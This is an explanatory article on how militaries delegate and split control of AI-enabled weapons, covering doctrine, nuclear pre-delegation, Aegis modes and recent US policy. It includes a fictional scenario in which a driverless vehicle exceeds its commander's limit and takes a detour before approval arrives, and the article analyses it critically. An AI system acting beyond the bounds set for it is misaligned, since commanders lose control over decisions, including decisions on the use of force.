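# Delegated and split control of AI-enabled weapons, and de facto autonomy inside a chain of command

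## Command, control and the path of an order to fire

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find, identify and rank targets, and in some cases to attack them. An AI-enabled weapon is a weapon that uses AI in this way, together with its targeting software. The headquarters that issues the orders, the unit in the field, the operator at the screen, the staff who maintain the software and the company that supplied it all influence what the weapon does. Under delegated control, a superior hands control to a subordinate or a machine on stated conditions. Under split control, different people or bodies each hold part of the control over one weapon. De facto autonomy arises when a unit, an operator or a machine decides on the use of force in practice, though orders still reserve that decision to someone else. Outsiders can easily miss it because the organisation chart does not change.

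Most of the vocabulary for describing these arrangements comes from ordinary military practice, and much of it is older than the software.

### Command and control

Command is the legal authority to give orders, and responsibility for their consequences. Control is the means of directing and correcting what forces or weapons do, such as a radio net, a video feed, a reporting routine or an abort button. A colonel whose radios have failed still commands the battalion but has very little control over it. Control can also exist without command, as when a technician can change a drone's software but has no authority to give orders.

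Official definitions do not always separate command and control so sharply. The U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* quotes the American definition, which treats "command and control" as a single activity, "the exercise of authority and direction by a properly designated commander" over the forces assigned to a mission. Australian doctrine separates them. As *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and uses them to decide and lead. Control is a narrower authority over part of what subordinate organisations do, tied to carrying out orders. This is still a right, whereas control in the everyday sense is a practical ability. The practical sense matters more with weapons, since a right to correct a missile is of little use to someone who has no link to it.

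The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the current American policy on AI in national security, defines the chain of command as "the properly designated succession of individuals" through which "authority, direction, and control" pass in pursuit of a lawful objective. A machine therefore cannot be a link in the chain. The memorandum defines controllability as "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to "take corrective action as needed", but this definition doesn't specify who does the monitoring and correcting. On these words alone, a weapon could be fully controllable by somebody outside the chain of command.

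Many Western armies combine a strict chain of command with mission command, in which superiors state the aim and the limits and subordinates choose the means. The U.S. Army's manual on mission command, *ADP 6-0* (2019), traces the idea to Prussia. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff from 1857, held that no plan reaches with any certainty past the first meeting with the enemy's main force, and that a commander who keeps intervening takes over work that belongs to others. The manual also reprints an American example. In April 1864 Ulysses Grant told William Sherman to break up the Confederate army under Joseph Johnston and to push as far into enemy country as possible. Grant left the plan of campaign to Sherman and asked only to see it early.

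In a modern order, the "commander's intent" serves the same function as Grant's letter. It briefly states the operation's purpose and the result the commander wants, and it sets the bounds within which subordinates may improvise. The commander must judge how much freedom to give them. According to the U.S. Army, the factors to weigh include the level of risk, the unit's training, the trust between the people involved, and the degree of legal and ethical ambiguity. The Army adds that commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility.

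It is an open question whether a machine can fill Sherman's role under mission command. Hepworth and colleagues argue that as robots become more autonomous, the human role shifts from controlling them to commanding them. In their view, "meaningful human control", a phrase long common in debates about regulating autonomous weapons, assumes low machine autonomy and a habit of micromanagement. But mission command rests on mutual trust, shared understanding and disciplined initiative. Asked whether a machine can meet the doctrine's principles, they answer "Yes and No" for several, depending on context. The analogy between a machine and a human subordinate therefore seems to hold in part. A lieutenant who understands the commander's intent can notice that an order no longer makes sense and act accordingly. An army that wants to rely on a targeting program to do the same has to establish that the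 program can do so in the conditions where it will run.

### Who may open fire

Subordinates who are free to choose their means are still bound by rules of engagement, which are orders stating when, where and against whom they may use force. *JP 3-01*, the American joint doctrine for defence against aircraft and missiles, gives the example of rules that forbid a pilot to fire at an aircraft beyond visual range or across an international border. Under American rules, a unit commander always has the right and the obligation to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent.

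Inside those rules, someone has to approve each attack or each kind of attack. Engagement authority is the right, held by a named post, to approve an attack on a given kind of target. Air defenders have worked out the surrounding steps in unusual detail, because they have little time and a mistake can bring down an airliner or a friendly jet. *JP 3-01* separates engagement authority from two other powers. Identification authority is the right to classify an unknown object as friendly or hostile. Commit authority is the right to prepare an attack on it, for instance by sending a fighter to intercept it or telling a missile battery to track it. Commit authority does not include the right to order the battery to fire, which requires engagement authority, and a unit that holds both must still decide separately to engage. A commander may delegate commit authority to the tactical level but keep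 engagement authority higher up, so that a junior headquarters does not escalate a conflict by accident.

The level of command that decides whether to fire also depends on the target. In the doctrine's example, the lowest-level short-range fire units may decide to engage cruise missiles and unmanned aircraft, and surface-to-air missile units may do so for ballistic missiles, while the decision to shoot at a crewed enemy aircraft normally stays with a sector commander or higher. The pattern makes sense given the risks of delay and error, since a cruise missile leaves little time to respond and has nobody on board.

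Three further terms describe how tightly a headquarters controls its batteries. Under centralised control, a fire unit must ask permission to engage each target. Under decentralised control, the headquarters monitors the units and intervenes only by exception, for instance to stop two batteries firing at the same aircraft. "Autonomous operations" begin when a unit loses all communication with its headquarters; the term is unrelated to AI. The unit's commander then takes full responsibility for engaging targets under the rules and orders already in force. This gives the commander a lot of freedom, but it is not de facto autonomy, because higher command anticipated the situation and provided for it in writing.

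### Hold, tight and free

A separate setting, the weapons control status, governs what a crew may shoot at. *Machines Under Command*, an opinion essay in The American Mind, defines three levels. Under "weapons hold" a crew may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight" it may fire only at targets it has positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons free" it may fire at anything it has not positively identified as friendly. Moving from tight to free therefore allows a crew to fire at an aircraft it has not identified.

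The essay argues more broadly that these settings already answer how to govern autonomous weapons. Commanders would set a status for a machine as they do for a battery, based on how hard it is to tell friend from foe in that place. In a declared conflict zone in the Taiwan Strait, with large warships and little civilian traffic, tight or free might be defensible. In the middle of Tehran, the status would be hold, and a person would authorise each attack. The scheme is attractive because a status has a name and someone is responsible for it, so the public can ask who chose it.

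The essay's argument has considerable merit, but the settings carry over less smoothly than it suggests. They regulate what follows an identification and assume that somebody competent has made it. When software does the identifying, a commander who orders "weapons tight" is trusting the classifier. This problem already exists with Patriot missile batteries and Aegis warships, which can identify targets automatically. *JP 3-01* warns that this function, though useful when the sky is crowded, can also lead to mistaken identity, friendly fire and attacks on civilians. The settings also let a crew on weapons hold fire in self-defence. The essay's version of hold for machines requires a human to authorise each attack and omits that exception without comment, although a commander would need to know whether a drone may fire to protect itself or a nearby unit.

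### Three kinds of AI-enabled weapon

The most widely used definitions come from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). They depend on who selects the target, not on how sophisticated the machine is. The directive also sets review rules for new weapons. In June 2026, the White House ordered the department to update it.

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, though it may still track, identify and propose targets, time the shot and steer itself to the target. The boundary depends on what counts as a specific group. The U.S. Department of Defense counts a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. If an operator sends a missile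 at a particular column of tanks on a road, the operator has selected the target, but if the operator sends it to look for any tank of a certain model in the next valley, the missile selects the target.

The distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is clearer on paper than in practice. Makers and users *intend* a semi-autonomous weapon to engage only targets an operator has selected. The category includes "fire and forget" missiles that find their target after launch, provided crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the selected target is in view when the seeker switches on. If the crew follows those procedures carelessly, the missile may pick out something nobody selected. Some weapons have both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous mode. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, calls the lack of agreement on what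 "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap.

A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets or plans for a person to approve. It does not carry out the attack, and the weapon used may be an ordinary artillery shell. The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so targeting software that is separate from any weapon appears to fall outside it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, out of concern about AI-made target lists and operational plans.

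People often sort the same weapons by where the human stands in relation to the "loop", the repeating cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, matches these positions to the categories of weapon. A human is "in the loop" of a semi-autonomous weapon, because the weapon engages only what the human has selected. A human is "on the loop" of a supervised autonomous weapon, and can watch it and halt an attack. Without such supervision, the human is "out of the loop". If the human does nothing, a semi-autonomous weapon does not fire, but a supervised one does. The U.S. Department of Defense therefore counts supervised weapons as autonomous weapons. It expects the operator to be able to stop them before the damage becomes unacceptable, which requires a working link and enough time.

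American policy does not insist on either position, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service stresses that this means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to employ the weapon, not manual control of it. A commander can make many of those decisions hours before launch.

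### One strike in eight steps

Two more terms help in following an order down to the weapon. Formal authority is the right to decide, as laid down in orders and law. Effective control is the practical ability to determine what a weapon or unit does. (Courts that try commanders for the crimes of their troops give "effective control" a narrower meaning.)

In an invented case, a brigade holds a stretch of front along a river. One of its battalions has a reconnaissance drone and a small attack drone that destroys itself on its target. A targeting program at brigade headquarters collects the video from every drone in the area. As in air defence, identification, commitment and engagement are separate powers with different holders.

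1. Preparation. The division commander issues the rules of engagement: units may attack military vehicles east of the river, but nothing within 200 metres of an inhabited house. The brigade commander holds engagement authority for vehicles and passes it for the night to the duty officer at headquarters. Formal authority lies with these two commanders. The practical means lie with the brigade's software staff, who turn the orders into settings: a boundary on a map, a list of target types, a minimum confidence score, and a rule for what the attack drone does if it loses its radio link. No AI is running yet, but a supplier has already trained the recognition model, and that training largely fixes what the software will label a tank.

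2. Detection. The battalion commander has the right to decide where the reconnaissance drone looks, and its crew steer it. Detection software scans the video and marks a warm shape under some trees. After hours of footage the crew look mostly where the marks appear, so a vehicle that the software misses will probably escape everyone's notice.

3. Identification. The battalion's intelligence officer holds identification authority, delegated from brigade. The officer has the video, a map of friendly positions and the software's label, "tank, 87 per cent". In practice the officer and the software share this step. The officer can reject the label or ask the crew for another pass, but the label was there before the officer looked.

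4. Ranking. The targeting officer at brigade has the right to decide which targets come first. The targeting program, a decision-support system, holds forty candidates tonight. It sorts them by military value, distance and the drones at hand, puts the tank third and proposes the battalion's attack drone for it. The targeting officer can reorder the list, though whoever set the weights in the program has already settled most of the order.

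5. Commitment. The battalion's operations officer holds commit authority and orders the attack drone to take off and circle two kilometres short of the tank. The pilot flies it, and navigation software holds the course when the enemy jams satellite signals. Nobody in the battalion has the right to strike.

6. Approval. The duty officer at brigade holds engagement authority, and at this step alone do the orders place the decision to attack this target. The officer's practical means are a screen and two buttons, one to approve and one to refuse. On the screen are a still image, the label, an estimate of the danger to nearby houses and a countdown of the drone's battery. AI approves nothing here, but software produced or selected almost everything the officer is looking at.

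7. Release. The order goes down to the pilot, whose formal authority covers this tank and no other vehicle. The pilot finds it in the attack drone's camera, draws a box around it and presses a key. For these few seconds the pilot alone has the practical means of choosing what the drone will hit. Tracking software then takes over the aim.

8. Final run and impact. The duty officer keeps the right to cancel until the drone strikes. Four hundred metres out, jamming cuts the link. From that moment neither the duty officer nor the pilot can correct anything, and the tracking software steers. If the tank passes behind a barn and a different vehicle comes out on the far side, the software determines which of them the drone follows.

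As long as the drone hits the tank in the pilot's box, it is a semi-autonomous weapon with a human in the loop at steps 6 and 7. In the barn case, that description may barely apply. Under the American directive, a weapon that cannot complete an attack as its commander and operator intend should break off or get further input from the operator. Once the link is lost, the drone cannot get that input, and whether it breaks off depends on a lost-link rule that the software staff entered at step 1 and that the duty officer may never have heard of.

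The weapon would become autonomous under one more setting, in which the pilot draws no box and the drone searches the area by itself for anything that scores above the minimum. Everyone would keep the same rank and post, and the duty officer would still press the same button at step 6. But the approval would cover an area and a type of vehicle, and the software, rather than the pilot, would choose the particular vehicle. The pilot would be on the loop while the link held and out of the loop once it was lost.

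The decision to use force can also move elsewhere without a change of weapon, while everyone remains in post and under orders. A pilot who has watched several tanks drive away while brigade deliberated may start going straight from step 5 to step 7 and reporting afterwards. A duty officer with a full queue may approve every item within seconds, so that the label from step 3 and the ranking from step 4 determine what gets approved. Software staff under pressure to find more targets may lower the minimum score without telling anyone outside their office. In all three cases, the division commander's rules remain in force and the roster still lists the duty officer as the holder of engagement authority.

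## Delegated control: what a commander hands down

In the river example, the duty officer could approve a strike on the tank because the brigade commander had handed down that authority for the night. How much authority the commander handed down depends on the terms. They should specify who receives it, which targets it covers, where and for how long it applies, and how much expected civilian harm the recipient may accept. They should also specify whether the recipient may pass the authority on and how the commander can take it back.

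The brigade's orders cover some of these questions well. They give the power to a named post, only against military vehicles east of the river, and only until morning. The ban on striking within 200 metres of an inhabited house sets a rough limit on civilian harm, though it would not protect a family sheltering in an abandoned army truck. The orders do not specify whether the duty officer may leave a sergeant at the screen for an hour. The commander can withdraw the power by telephone, but doing so will not stop a drone that has already lost its link.

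Some militaries let commanders approve strikes only up to a set number of expected civilian deaths, and refer strikes above that number to someone more senior rather than forbidding them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the New York Times reported, American air commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians.

Terms matter even more when the recipient is a machine, which has no common sense to fill the gaps. In The Cipher Brief's *A Path to Understanding Autonomy in Defense Technology*, defence columnist Joey Gagnard argues that a commander can delegate control to a machine while keeping command and all responsibility for the mission. In his examples, a commander might let a machine search an area for the enemy or, in a major war with no civilians present, identify and destroy targets in a defined area. A lieutenant could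 work with the second order, but it gives a machine few terms beyond the area. It sets no end time, lists no target types, and assumes that no civilians are present, which somebody has to keep checking.

### Always and never

Nuclear planners faced this trade-off long before armed drones existed. The American political scientist Peter Feaver called it the "always/never" problem: nuclear weapons must always fire when the leadership orders it and must never fire otherwise. In a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology (2020), the nuclear strategy scholar Vipin Narang describes it as a balance between positive control, which makes sure the weapon works on command, and negative control, which prevents any other use. Strengthening negative control can weaken positive control. For example, a coded lock that stops a rogue colonel from firing a weapon also stops a loyal one if headquarters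 is destroyed before it can send the code.

Feaver's *Command and Control in Emerging Nuclear Nations* (1992) also distinguishes assertive from delegative control. Under assertive control, political leaders keep the power to fire, using measures such as coded locks and rules that require two people to act together. Under delegative control, they give field commanders that power in advance. Assertive control reduces the risk that someone fires by mistake or without permission, but it can leave the force helpless if an enemy strikes the capital first. Delegative control makes it more likely that the force can still respond, at a greater risk of mistaken or unauthorized firing.

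Narang later questioned whether states divide so neatly. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *When and Why Cede Nuclear Authority* (2019), he argues that every nuclear state gives up the *ability* to use its weapons at some point, regardless of who has the *authority* to do so under its orders. On this view, the useful question is when leaders hand over the ability: some do it in peacetime, others early in a crisis, and others only late in one. Arceneaux argues in an essay that handing it over early endangers crisis stability. Narang's point applies well beyond nuclear weapons, because anyone with the ability to use a weapon has effective control of it, even without formal authority. A unit that receives a weapon it can fire unaided has that ability from the day of delivery.

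If a drone needs a radio link for its final approval, it fails the "always" test as soon as the enemy jams the link, but letting it carry on without the link puts the "never" at risk. One unauthorised nuclear launch would be a catastrophe, so governments accept great expense and inconvenience to prevent it. With thousands of cheap drones, however, some wrong attacks are close to certain. If each of 10,000 drones had a one-in-a-thousand chance of attacking the wrong object, the army should expect ten such attacks, and a commander who launches the drones is accepting an error rate.

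The average also doesn't show whether mistakes are spread out or clustered. Ten thousand soldiers make mostly separate mistakes, but 10,000 drones may run the same recognition model and so misidentify the same things. The expected number of wrong attacks is still ten, but there could be none for months and then a hundred in one afternoon, when buses in an unfamiliar colour scheme appear along the whole front.

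### Eisenhower's instructions

President Dwight Eisenhower had to decide what American generals should do if a Soviet attack had begun and nobody could reach him. He chose pre-delegation, which means granting authority in advance for use under stated conditions. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that obtains and publishes declassified documents, he began in the mid-1950s with instructions for using nuclear weapons in the air defence of American territory, and later supported broader instructions for other kinds of attack. In May 1957 he signed guidelines that, as Burr recounts, became the basis for more detailed planning by the State and Defense Departments, and in late 1959 he approved the resulting instructions to commanders. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) gave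 the public its first documentary proof of pre-delegation.

The terms were fairly precise. The recipients included the heads of Strategic Air Command, which ran the bomber force, and of the European and Atlantic commands. One situation in which they could act, according to the National Security Archive, was a nuclear attack on American territory when the president could not be reached. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* required that the attack be confirmed by procedures the president had approved and that communication with the Joint Chiefs of Staff be impossible. Its *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* also bound the Atlantic commander to any agreements with allies when launching from their soil, and required him to warn his bomber crews that they might be recalled before they reached the target area. The possibility of recall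 made the grant partly reversible while the bombers were in the air, but a ballistic missile cannot be recalled after launch.

Practice in the Pacific was looser. Radio contact between Admiral Harry Felt's headquarters in Hawaii and Washington failed for some part of almost every day, so a condition that sounds catastrophic was routine for him. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied the Pacific command as an analyst before he leaked the Pentagon Papers, later wrote that Felt had passed the authority further down, to commanders who regularly lost contact with Hawaii. The published text of the bomber force's instructions omits the still-secret paragraph on operational limits, so outsiders can't tell from it what Eisenhower allowed on that point. A lost-link rule for a drone can raise the same problem, because a loss of contact that seems exceptional at headquarters may be routine at the front, where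 jamming is constant.

### A lieutenant and a machine

In War on the Rocks' *Secret Agent Man*, Adam Elkus, then a doctoral student in computational social science, argued that we should ask how much authority people will give to an agent that acts for them, rather than worry about "autonomy", a term that covers everything from a thermostat to an advanced robot. Economists study this question as the principal-agent problem, and officers face it whenever they send teenagers with rifles into a fight. A superior must judge whether the agent will do the job with acceptable military and ethical consequences.

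The comparison weakens once one asks what intent, discretion and refusal mean for each kind of agent.

A lieutenant told to stop tanks from crossing the river knows why the brigade wants them stopped, and can see that the situation has changed when a crew climbs out with raised hands. A machine works from a stand-in for the commander's intent, such as a list of target types or a score to maximise. According to Elkus, a program with fixed rules may encounter a case its designer never foresaw, and a program that weighs options against a goal may rank highest an option nobody wanted.

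A machine's discretion also differs from a lieutenant's. A commander can describe a lieutenant's discretion in words and widen it as trust grows, but a machine's discretion is whatever its settings permit, and it can be hard to work out what those settings mean in practice. Lowering the minimum confidence score from 80 to 60 per cent gives the drone more freedom, but the commander cannot tell from the number which extra vehicles it will now attack.

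Machines fall furthest short of human subordinates in their ability to refuse. Soldiers have a duty to refuse a plainly criminal order. A drone can break off an attack when a preset condition occurs, but only if someone thought of the condition and the sensors detect it. This rigidity has a benefit, since a machine does not panic or take revenge, but an army that replaces a pilot with software still removes one of the people who might have refused.

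### The captain's choice on an Aegis warship

Aegis, the combat system on American destroyers and cruisers, links radar, computers and missiles to defend a ship and those near it. Crews have delegated control to it for decades. Before a threat appears, they prepare "doctrine statements", rules that combine features such as an object's speed, height, range, heading and identification signals. The captain decides which statements to activate and in which mode. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes the modes in *Army of None* (2018). In most of them, a person must still act before the ship launches a missile. In Auto-Special mode, the system fires at anything that fits the active statement unless someone stops it.

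A captain who selects Auto-Special orders the ship to fire at every object that meets a set condition, for as long as the mode is on. The captain has thus decided on every later shot, but only as a shot at something that meets the condition. If the condition consists of speed, height, range and heading, the system takes no account of anything else about the object. A distress call on a civilian frequency, for example, will not stop the ship from firing unless a sailor hears it and intervenes in time.

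How much the captain has decided therefore depends on how well *P* fits the surroundings. On the open ocean in wartime, almost anything that skims the waves towards the ship at close to the speed of sound is a missile. The captain has already considered what matters about each shot, and a second look would only add delay. In a crowded strait, the same statement may cover objects the captain never pictured. The decision also becomes outdated as the ship moves and airliners change their routes, or if a ceasefire begins. A captain who chose the mode an hour ago while looking at the radar picture has decided more about the next shot than one who left it on overnight.

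The captain's choice is more than a formality but less than approval of each target. It is closer to the brigade commander's order than to the duty officer's button. It is defensible at sea because the list of expected threats is short, physical features separate those threats from most other traffic, and the crew can stop the firing. These conditions may all be absent when a drone is looking for tanks among farm vehicles.

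### Devitt's advance control directives

The philosopher and cognitive scientist S. Kate Devitt (2023), in a chapter also titled *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes turning this kind of advance choice into a formal procedure. She argues that careful moral reasoning takes time and that training can speed it up only so far. Some weapons act too fast for such reasoning, while others, such as an undersea drone on a long patrol, act so rarely that the people watching lose concentration. She therefore wants commanders to do the reasoning beforehand and record it in an "advance control directive".

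Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients set out which treatments they want if they can no longer decide for themselves. To prepare the military version, a commander, lawyers, engineers and simulation specialists run the weapon through many scenarios. They slow down a fast system so that people can discuss each of its decisions, and speed up a slow one so that people stay attentive. The directive describes the weapon and its weak points, the terrain and weather in which it may operate, the missions it may carry out, the legal duties that apply and the risks the commander will accept. It also assigns responsibility for each function and specifies what the machine must log. The officer who signs it must know the system intimately, while more senior commanders need a summary good enough for them to accept ultimate responsibility.

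Devitt acknowledges that the precedent from medicine is discouraging. Advance care directives have helped some patients, but plenty of evidence shows that they often fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Illness changes quickly, and few conversations go deep enough to cover what later happens. She answers that designers can restrict a machine to functions that people are able to plan for, and that a machine won't change its mind about the agreement. That is a fair answer for her less controversial examples, such as a robot searching a tunnel for trapped miners, but it is weaker where an enemy is trying to create situations that the planners never rehearsed. She herself gives the example of image software that identifies cardboard wheels, made to fool it, as a truck with 95 per cent confidence.

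The analogy has another weakness. A doctor or relative reads the patient's care directive at the bedside and can consider what the patient would have wanted in circumstances it does not cover. Once a weapon has lost contact, no one can interpret its control directive in this way, so the directive has to replace human judgement at the critical moment instead of guiding it.

Devitt's list of what a directive would contain covers a delegation's missions, conditions and responsibility well, but it has no separate entry for an expiry date, a limit on civilian harm or a way to withdraw the delegation. These would be easy to add, because she offers the list as indicative and leaves the details to each state. The proposal's best feature may be its demand on the people who brief the commander. In her view, a commander who signs on partial or slanted information has not made a free decision and cannot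 bear full moral responsibility for it. A directive would at least record what the commander knew when signing.

### Commanding a machine by intent

Hepworth and colleagues use "meaningful human command" in a different sense, to mean mission command extended to machines. Part of their case is that a weapon under constant supervision needs a constant radio link, which the enemy can attack. A machine that can act within agreed bounds keeps working when the link fails.

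To find out how far mission command suits machines, Hepworth and colleagues start from ratings that Robert Bunker published in 2020 for the Association of the United States Army, then revise them upwards. The "Yes and No" answers mentioned earlier come from Bunker's ratings and appear below as "in part".

| Principle of mission command | Can a machine meet it? Bunker (2020) | Revised rating by Hepworth and colleagues |
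|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | In part | Yes, as functional confidence |
| Commander's intent | In part | Yes |
| Mission orders | In part | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | In part | Yes, within set bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

Trust stays at "No" because it must be mutual, and a machine cannot trust its commander even if the commander gains confidence in it. Two of the new "Yes" ratings also carry important qualifications. "Functional confidence" means that the machine has a working model of the mission and its limits, which is much less than a subordinate's understanding of why the mission matters.

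The revised ratings are based on a fictional scenario in which a driverless vehicle carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital under fire. The commander picks one of three routes and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and to report with a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. When dust could reveal its position, the vehicle slows down, which adds 2 to 3 per cent, within the limit. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour while it is under way and approves it, and the soldier reaches surgery.

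Hepworth and colleagues regard the detour as mission command at its best, and with a wounded soldier on board most people would agree. But they acknowledge that the vehicle exceeded its limit and that the approval came afterwards. Suppose the vehicle carried a missile and the limit concerned the distance to the nearest house. If it requested permission, got no reply, went ahead and received approval later, a decision on the use of force would have moved from the commander to the machine. Whether that counts as delegation depends on what the order allows the vehicle to do when nobody answers, which the order in the story doesn't specify. If the commander had written "use your best route if you lose contact", the detour would have been an authorised choice.

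The story is also weak evidence for the ratings. Its creators decided that the vehicle would read the situation correctly, and choosing a road is much easier to define than deciding whether a person is a lawful target. The story illustrates what commanding a machine could look like, but it does not show whether an armed machine could earn the same ratings in a real trial.

### What Washington has handed down since 2025

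American policy has moved towards more delegation, though most of the new powers are for preparing weapons rather than firing them. The best-known step is the Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), a memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 10 July. It lets "O-6" commanders (colonels, or captains in the navy) buy, test and train with small drones, including prototypes and models that their own troops have built from approved parts. They may also grant the security clearance a drone's software needs before use.

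By the terms set out above, this is a careful grant. It specifies a rank and a class of equipment, bars the colonels from delegating the authority further, and does not authorize anyone to open fire. The colonels may test autonomous drones only if they are non-lethal, and only in controlled environments and in coordination with the base commander.

Hegseth's plan for software may prove more important for control. In the same memorandum, the Department of Defense calls for updates within hours, after an automated security check and quick command approval, and for data that allow models to be retrained every night. Soldiers at the front need this speed because the enemy adapts just as fast. But frequent updates make earlier tests a less reliable basis for delegation. A commander who learned on Monday what a drone's software classifies as a tank may be delegating on Tuesday to software that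 classifies targets slightly differently. An advance control directive signed after weeks of simulation would have the same problem.

Discretion over actual engagements grew in a narrower field, the defence of bases in the United States against drones. The Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland* (C-UAS stands for countering unmanned aircraft systems) summarises new guidance that Hegseth signed in December 2025. Commanders may now act beyond the fence line, and unauthorised surveillance can count as a threat. The department deliberately left out "overly prescriptive engagement criteria", to show trust in commanders and give them flexibility. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that base commanders also gained authority to determine what is a threat. The guidance left much of the remaining detail to the commanders, who had 60 days to write procedures for their own installations.

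A further memorandum, dated 28 September 2026, set rules for the officials who approve counter-drone equipment. Executive Gov reports that anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone office. Legal reviews of these weapons should take no more than ten days once the reviewers have the information they need. If tests point to a low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim approvals while the paperwork continues. The department said the rules on operational use had not changed. A corrected version followed on 5 November. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the new version removed references to a deputy general counsel and sent completed legal reviews through the task force's legal adviser.

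Under the September memorandum, the same officials can still refuse a request, but they must now justify a refusal in writing. Vincent (2026) noted in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* that they must also treat delay itself as an operational risk. This is reasonable, since a base without working defences is also in danger. But a reviewer who has doubts and ten days to resolve them now has more reason to approve the request.

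In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine on how American forces choose targets, but did not publish it. Bloomberg News reviewed it and, in a report carried by NDTV, described a new chapter on the future. The chapter contrasts today's systems, in which a human initiates actions, with ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that faster warfare and rivals' progress may require completely autonomous systems. Elsewhere the doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight, and it keeps commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area.

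When asked about the report, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The reply is consistent with the doctrine, because the official was describing the present and the chapter describes a possible future. A forecast in a doctrine manual also does not authorize commanders to activate any system.

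The official's reply did not explain which decisions are critical. Aegis in Auto-Special mode selects and fires at targets by itself, so the claim holds only if the Pentagon does not count its older, rule-based software as AI. If the forecast comes true, the person at the screen will be on the loop, and an attack will go ahead when that person hesitates, looks away or is busy with another attack. A commander who accepts that arrangement will need to decide in advance how many attacks one person may watch at once and what the machine does when nobody is watching.

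## Split control: one weapon in several hands

In the river example, the brigade commander handed engagement authority to one duty officer for one night. Control of the drone was still split, because the attack also depended on a pilot, a recognition model, a radio link and a lost-link rule, none of which the duty officer controlled.

Armed forces split control of a weapon in three ways. They may require all the parties who share control to agree before the weapon can fire, as when two officers each have a key. They may let any one party act alone, as when every battery along a coast may shoot at an incoming missile. Or they may give each party a different step, so that one trains the model, another chooses the targets and another fires.

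Requiring the holders to agree makes misuse harder, because a rogue officer needs an accomplice, and it can also restrain a reckless leader. Letting any holder act alone makes it harder to stop the force from acting. Dividing the steps among the holders often serves neither purpose and mostly depends on who has the engineers, the budget or the aircraft.

### Keys, codes and votes

Nuclear forces have developed the most elaborate forms of split control. Under the American two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or with the equipment that launches it. Both people must be authorised, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong.

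A permissive action link is a lock built into a nuclear weapon that keeps it from arming until someone enters the right code. In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered these locks for the American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO, some of which sat on allied aircraft under light American guard. The unit kept the bomb and higher command kept the code, so neither could use the weapon alone. The two-person rule can fail if the two colleagues, who work in the same room and may be friends or share a grievance, conspire. Because the coded lock splits control between levels of command, even a whole crew acting together would lack the code.

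An unlock code can't split control of a weapon if the launch crew already knows it. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for Minuteman, the American land-based intercontinental missile, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had for years left the missiles' unlock code at eight zeros because it feared a real code might delay a launch. The Air Force denies that it ever used such a code. If Blair was right, every crew had the code that Washington believed it controlled.

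Minuteman crews work under a further check. The two officers in an underground control centre must turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Turning both keys casts only one vote. Each squadron of 50 missiles has five control centres, and an immediate launch takes votes from two of them. If only one vote arrives, a timer starts, and the missiles launch when it runs out unless any other centre cancels the launch first.

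In peacetime, four other crews can stop a rogue one. If an attack destroys those four centres, nobody is left to object, and the surviving crew can carry out the president's order alone without anyone changing a setting. A drone's software could work in the same way, holding a strike command until a second approval arrives or a set time passes without an objection. If the target were a tank about to drive off, the set time would have to be short, and a second approver who stayed silent might simply be busy.

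### How the odds change

Invented numbers can illustrate the advantages and disadvantages of each arrangement. Suppose each holder has a 1 per cent chance of misusing the weapon over a year, and a 5 per cent chance of being unable to act when a proper order comes, perhaps because a radio has broken. Suppose also that these risks are independent from one holder to another.

| Arrangement (invented numbers) | Chance of misuse | Chance that a proper order fails |
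|---|---|---|
| One holder | 1% | 5% |
| Two holders, both needed | 0.01% | 9.75% |
| Five holders, any two enough | about 0.1% | about 0.003% |
| Twenty holders, any one enough | about 18% | practically zero |
| Seven holders, each with a different step | about 7% | about 30% |

When the weapon needs two keys, misuse requires both holders to go rogue at once, which has probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. But a proper order now fails if either key fails, which has probability 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, almost double the 0.05 for a single holder.

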